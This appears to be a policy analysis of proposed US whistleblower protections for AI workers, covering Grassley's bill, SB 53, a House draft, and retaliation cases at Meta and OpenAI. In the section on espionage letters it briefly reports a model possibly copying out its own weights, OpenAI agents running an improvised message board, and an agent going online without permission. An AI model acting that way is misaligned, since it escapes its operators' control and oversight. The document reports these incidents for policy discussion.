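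A more serious limitation for AI workers is that the rule covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It would help the engineer if she told the SEC that her company had misled investors, but not if she took her hospital results to a Senate committee. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar ban for AI companies, because Grassley's bill would make such terms unenforceable against a whistleblower without penalising a company for writing them. They have a point. If employees stay silent because they don't know the law, making more terms unenforceable will not help them much unless somebody tells them.

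### Two dismissals at Meta

Employees also learn what is safe to say from what happens to their colleagues. In a 22 July 2026 letter to Meta's leaders, Grassley (2026) raised the cases of Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, the two researchers who had helped his committee anonymously before Meta dismissed them. DeFriez studied how people used Meta's virtual reality products, and Sevedge worked on its wearable devices.

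Almost everything public about their dismissals comes from their lawyers. According to the lawyers' letter, which Grassley attached, DeFriez used Meta's internal platform in September 2025 to share a *Washington Post* article about the disclosures. Human resources deleted his post. When he complained, his manager told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months. He went on medical leave, and when he returned in January his manager told him to do no more work. Meta gave him notice on 13 January 2026. It dismissed Sevedge on 20 May, the day he was due to travel for a research project, without telling his supervisor beforehand. The lawyers say both men had excellent performance reviews. They also say Sevedge was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time, and that DeFriez was the only one on his, as far as he knew.

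Meta had tried to learn the anonymous whistleblowers' names. In November 2025 it asked Jason Sattizahn, a former colleague who had testified publicly, about them, and a court upheld his refusal to answer. It tried again when it cross-examined him in a lawsuit brought by New Mexico. But the lawyers think the Senate committee may have accidentally revealed the two men's identities. It had published their declarations, which described their jobs and the concerns they had raised internally. Meta had also learned the titles of documents they had handed over and could check its records to see who had opened them. Congress can therefore expose a whistleblower while trying to help, and a ban on retaliation would not prevent that.

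Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation, and the lawyers expect it to defend both dismissals this way. The explanation is plausible for Sevedge. NDTV reported that Meta was laying off nearly 8,000 people, about 10% of its workforce, around then, though a company could also use a mass layoff to get rid of a whistleblower. The layoffs do less to explain the dismissal of DeFriez, who got his notice four months earlier.

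Grassley asked Meta to explain the dismissals and to say whether it had ever fired anyone for disclosing information to Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) lists all the questions, which Meta had until early August to answer. Meta does not appear to have answered publicly. The previous September, a spokesperson had called the underlying claims about child safety "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, according to WCPO.

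In his letter, Grassley also returned to Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Meta policy executive he had asked about in April 2025. She alleges in a lawsuit that Meta sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales. A few days before the letter, Senator Josh Hawley had accused Meta of using arbitration, a private alternative to court, to gag her (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026).

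If the lawyers' account is accurate, the two researchers had good reason to fear retaliation, and anonymity did not protect them. Even if Meta had an innocent reason for the dismissals, they could frighten colleagues who cannot see that reason. However, these are one side's allegations, and they concern children's safety on social media and virtual reality headsets, not the most advanced AI models. The men also raised concerns about compliance with a children's privacy law, so their position differed from that of an engineer whose company is doing something dangerous but legal.

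A dispute at OpenAI is closer to Grassley's subject. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about why it fired her. The value of a whistleblower law in such a case would therefore depend heavily on how much the employee had to prove.

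## Safety and national security: what the bill protects

Grassley's bill covers reports about two subjects, which the text published by the U.S. Senate calls AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations. An employee who sued under the bill would first have to show that she had reported one of these.

The bill defines a security vulnerability as any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. A lapse counts even if it breaks no law and nobody has stolen anything. For example, an engineer could report that any employee can copy her company's best model onto a laptop. She could not rely on this part of the bill if the model were old and well behind its rivals.

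An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI. It can also be a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody breaks a law. The second clause would help the engineer with the hospital problem, because her test results make the danger specific and the threat to patients makes it substantial. She could be wrong and still have protection, provided her belief was reasonable.

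The standard comes from the law on federal employees that Grassley co-wrote, but the bill adds national security. It suits an industry with few rules to break. It also doesn't require a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase for decades, and courts haven't read it to mean a catastrophe. But the word "specific" would exclude many complaints. Jacob Coxon's complaint about the priorities of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be too general.

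Strictly, the bill protects employees who disclose a failure to respond to a danger, as Senator Chris Coons's office correctly put it. Sayidali and colleagues instead describe it as protecting employees who disclose the danger itself. If the hospital engineer emails her manager an hour after the test and he fires her immediately, the company could argue that she had no failure to report, because nobody had had time to respond. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by adding a few words.

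The engineer could take her report to:

- the Attorney General, a regulator or a law enforcement agency, which need not be a federal one
- any member or committee of Congress
- her supervisor
- anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

The bill would also protect the engineer if she testified or helped with an official investigation. It would not protect her if she went to a newspaper, posted on social media or told an outside safety organisation. It would probably not protect Joshua DeFriez's post on Meta's internal platform either. Keeping reports within official channels protects trade secrets, but it leaves the engineer with few options if officials do nothing.

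### Who makes the national-security argument

In the May 2025 release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the explicit national-security argument comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who introduced the House version of the bill with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. He said that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities was "a matter of national security" as well as workplace fairness. Two of the bill's outside supporters, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, made much the same argument. Grassley's own paragraph is about transparency and accountability.

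Grassley briefly linked AI whistleblowers to national security in July 2024, but the bill is better evidence of his concern. It puts model theft in a separate category with a lower threshold than other dangers, because a security lapse only has to make theft possible.

Grassley set out the concern at length a year later, in letters about Chinese espionage that he and Senator Jim Banks sent to nine AI companies on 29 April 2026. Banks's office published the standard text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators cited the case of a former Google employee, a Chinese national, whom a jury convicted of stealing information about the company's AI. They were most worried about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which hold its abilities. A thief who copies the weights gets something closer to a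 finished product than to plans for building one.

They sent each company nine questions and requested answers by 26 May. They asked how the company vets and monitors employees with special access, how many people can reach its model weights, and whether it believes it can keep the weights from Chinese spies. They also asked how many Chinese nationals it employs and whether it would tell the government about a theft.

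In their letter, the senators also asked whether OpenAI would notify the government if a model tried to copy out its own weights or otherwise defied its operator in a way that threatened national security. Less than two weeks after the letter, OpenAI's agents made the first entry on their improvised message board. Around the time OpenAI's answers were due, one of its teams saw an agent going online without permission. The company might reasonably have thought that this did not yet threaten national security, but the senators had asked about the right kind of problem.

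### Policing insiders without silencing them

None of the nine questions mentions whistleblowers. This is a surprising omission for Grassley, because tools that catch spies can also identify whistleblowers, who may likewise open files outside their usual work, copy them and contact someone outside the company. A company that improved its monitoring to satisfy Grassley and Banks could more easily find out who had opened documents that later reached Congress. The bill would not clearly forbid the company to search for that person, although it would forbid punishing them.

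Chinese employees may have an extra reason to keep quiet. The senators warned that Beijing targets ethnic Chinese people who work on advanced AI. An engineer from China who reported weak security might fear that her managers would start to suspect her.

A company could reduce the conflict without making theft easier. For instance, it could let its security staff investigate unusual copying of model weights but forbid managers from searching the same logs for people who had contacted Congress. It could require an outside lawyer to approve any search that might expose a whistleblower. It could also give employees a secure way to pass documents to officials, so that honest reports would be harder to mistake for theft. Grassley and Banks could have added a question about these measures to their nine.

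Still, the bill would make the letters more useful. A company has an incentive to tell two senators that its weights are safe, and the bill would protect an engineer who knows otherwise and says so. Grassley does not make this connection in the letters, but it is probably the best national-security argument for his bill.

### A dismissal under the bill

Here is a hypothetical example. A security engineer earns $300,000 a year at an AI company. She finds that former contractors can still download its newest model and tells a federal regulator. The company fires her two weeks later. Under the bill, her case might go like this:

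1. She files a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from the airline whistleblower law of 2000, which allows 90 days for this. The bill gives much longer periods for going to court, but they may not help someone who misses the first deadline.
2. She shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. It need not have been the only reason. The company can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.
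3. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she may sue in federal court and ask for a jury.
4. She wins 18 months after her dismissal. Her lost pay comes to $450,000, which the bill doubles to $900,000. She also gets interest, her legal costs, compensation for other losses and her job back with the same seniority.

This assumes she earned nothing in the meantime. If after six months she had found another job at $200,000 a year, courts would usually subtract those earnings, leaving $250,000 in back pay, or $500,000 after doubling.

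Step 2 matters most in cases like that of the OpenAI safety executive, where the company holds most of the evidence. If she could show that her warnings contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would need strong proof that it would have dismissed her anyway. The bill states this test for complaints at the Labor Department but does not repeat it for lawsuits. A judge would probably use the same test, but a company's lawyers could argue against it.

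The bill also protects only a "lawful act". If the engineer had downloaded the model herself to prove it could be stolen, the company could say she had broken the law.

### Does the bill upend nondisclosure agreements?

Grassley's assurance about NDAs, in an interview his office published, is fair if he meant whole agreements. But one clause of the bill bars any contract from waiving or altering the rights the bill creates. The security engineer's NDA would still stop her from giving the model to a competitor, describing its design on social media or taking her story to a newspaper, though it could not remove her protection for telling a regulator about the downloads. The same clause would stop a company from forcing an employee into private arbitration before she could seek help from the Labor Department or a court.

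### The gaps that critics see

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to close three gaps. One is that the bill helps whistleblowers only after they have spoken, because it has no equivalent of the SEC's rule against contracts that impede reports. Grassley could extend his anti-gag provision to AI companies' NDAs, but he would also need to add a penalty, since federal agencies often failed to comply with the provision.

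The bill also leaves out people the company does not pay. AI companies rely on outside researchers, including red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. A company can close their accounts if it dislikes what they find. The bill would cover a red-teamer working as a paid contractor, but not an unpaid academic. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access, which makes the gap harder to close than they suggest. Congress would have to distinguish testers who lost access for finding a danger from those who lost it for misusing the model, and many would claim they had been removed for finding a danger.

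The most expensive gap may be equity. Employees of private AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a court could well treat the cancellation of a former employee's shares as retaliation, but it is less clear how the court would value them. If the security engineer also lost shares worth $2 million, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo risked, her $900,000 would fall far short of making up for the loss. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out.

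They mistakenly write that the version Grassley and Coons offered as an amendment to the defence bill strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies. The 2025 bill already covers current and former independent contractors and includes the remedies in the example above.

Employers could instead object that the bill covers too much. It applies to almost any business that pays people, not only to companies that build AI. It also covers any breach of federal law "committed during" the development of AI, which, read literally, might include unpaid overtime at an AI laboratory. The phrase "appropriately respond" is also vague. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could report a minor security flaw and then call her dismissal retaliation.

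An employee who does poor work could use a whistleblower claim to try to keep her job, but the bill limits this risk. She would need a reasonable belief that the security flaw she reported could allow the theft of state-of-the-art AI, and her company could defeat her claim with good records of her poor work. Congress could exclude overtime complaints by limiting the bill's clause on legal violations to those that involve AI itself.

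### California's law and the House draft

Some AI workers already have a different kind of protection under California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The final law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The hospital engineer might qualify, but a colleague in sales who saw the same test results would not. The engineer's report would also have to concern either a violation of SB 53 by the company or a danger from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it.

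But SB 53 does more than Grassley's bill for people who have not yet reported a concern. It bars the companies it covers from making contracts that prevent protected reports, and it requires them to tell employees about their rights. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Grassley could add all three provisions to his bill.

A rival federal proposal appeared in June 2026. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a much wider law to gather comments, according to Representative Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its procedure and remedies for whistleblowers are almost the same as Grassley's, but it protects different reports:

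| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Only if it comes from a catastrophic risk | Probably, through a reference to the law on federal employees |
| Weak protection against model theft | Yes, for state-of-the-art AI | Only if it breaks SB 53 or creates a catastrophic danger | Only if it breaks federal law or fits the same reference |
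| People protected | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, defines an AI violation as only a breach of federal law. It covers other disclosures by reference to the federal employees' law, which includes dangers to public health or safety but does not mention national security. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes the protection as covering reports of violations of federal AI law and does not mention dangers. Although Obernolte had made the national-security case for Grassley's bill, his own draft drops that bill's category for security vulnerabilities.

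The draft would create new duties for AI companies, including publishing safety plans and undergoing independent audits, so employees would have more violations to report. Those duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the whistleblower protection has no end date. For the same three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could block parts of California's SB 53, though it is uncertain whether the law's whistleblower rules would count as regulating development.

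### Where the proposals stand

The U.S. Senate sent Grassley's bill, S. 1792, to Bill Cassidy's committee in May 2025. By July 2026, the committee had taken no recorded action on it, though the 22 advocacy groups had written to Cassidy urging him to act.

Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment, number 6115, on 24 June 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that senators filed more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that day and that the Senate ordered this one "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote and did not mean the Senate had rejected it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's version of the bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's, so the amendment still needed a vote on the Senate floor or a place in the final negotiations.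 There is no public sign that it has received either.

In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the Great American AI Act, which was still a draft. The FRONTIER Act proposes audits and transparency reports for the leading AI developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Grassley has little time to pass his protections with the defence bill, because bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If the protections don't pass before then, he will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress and have the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Grassley will lose his chairmanship, and with it much of his power to make companies answer him.

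The change could still help the bill. A Democrat will replace Cassidy as chair of the committee that has not acted on it, and three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats. One of them could take the lead, with Grassley as the main Republican supporter. In the House, Lieu and Trahan will be in the majority, so Democrats will have to choose between Lieu's broader protection for reporting dangerous but legal conduct and the narrower version in Trahan's draft.
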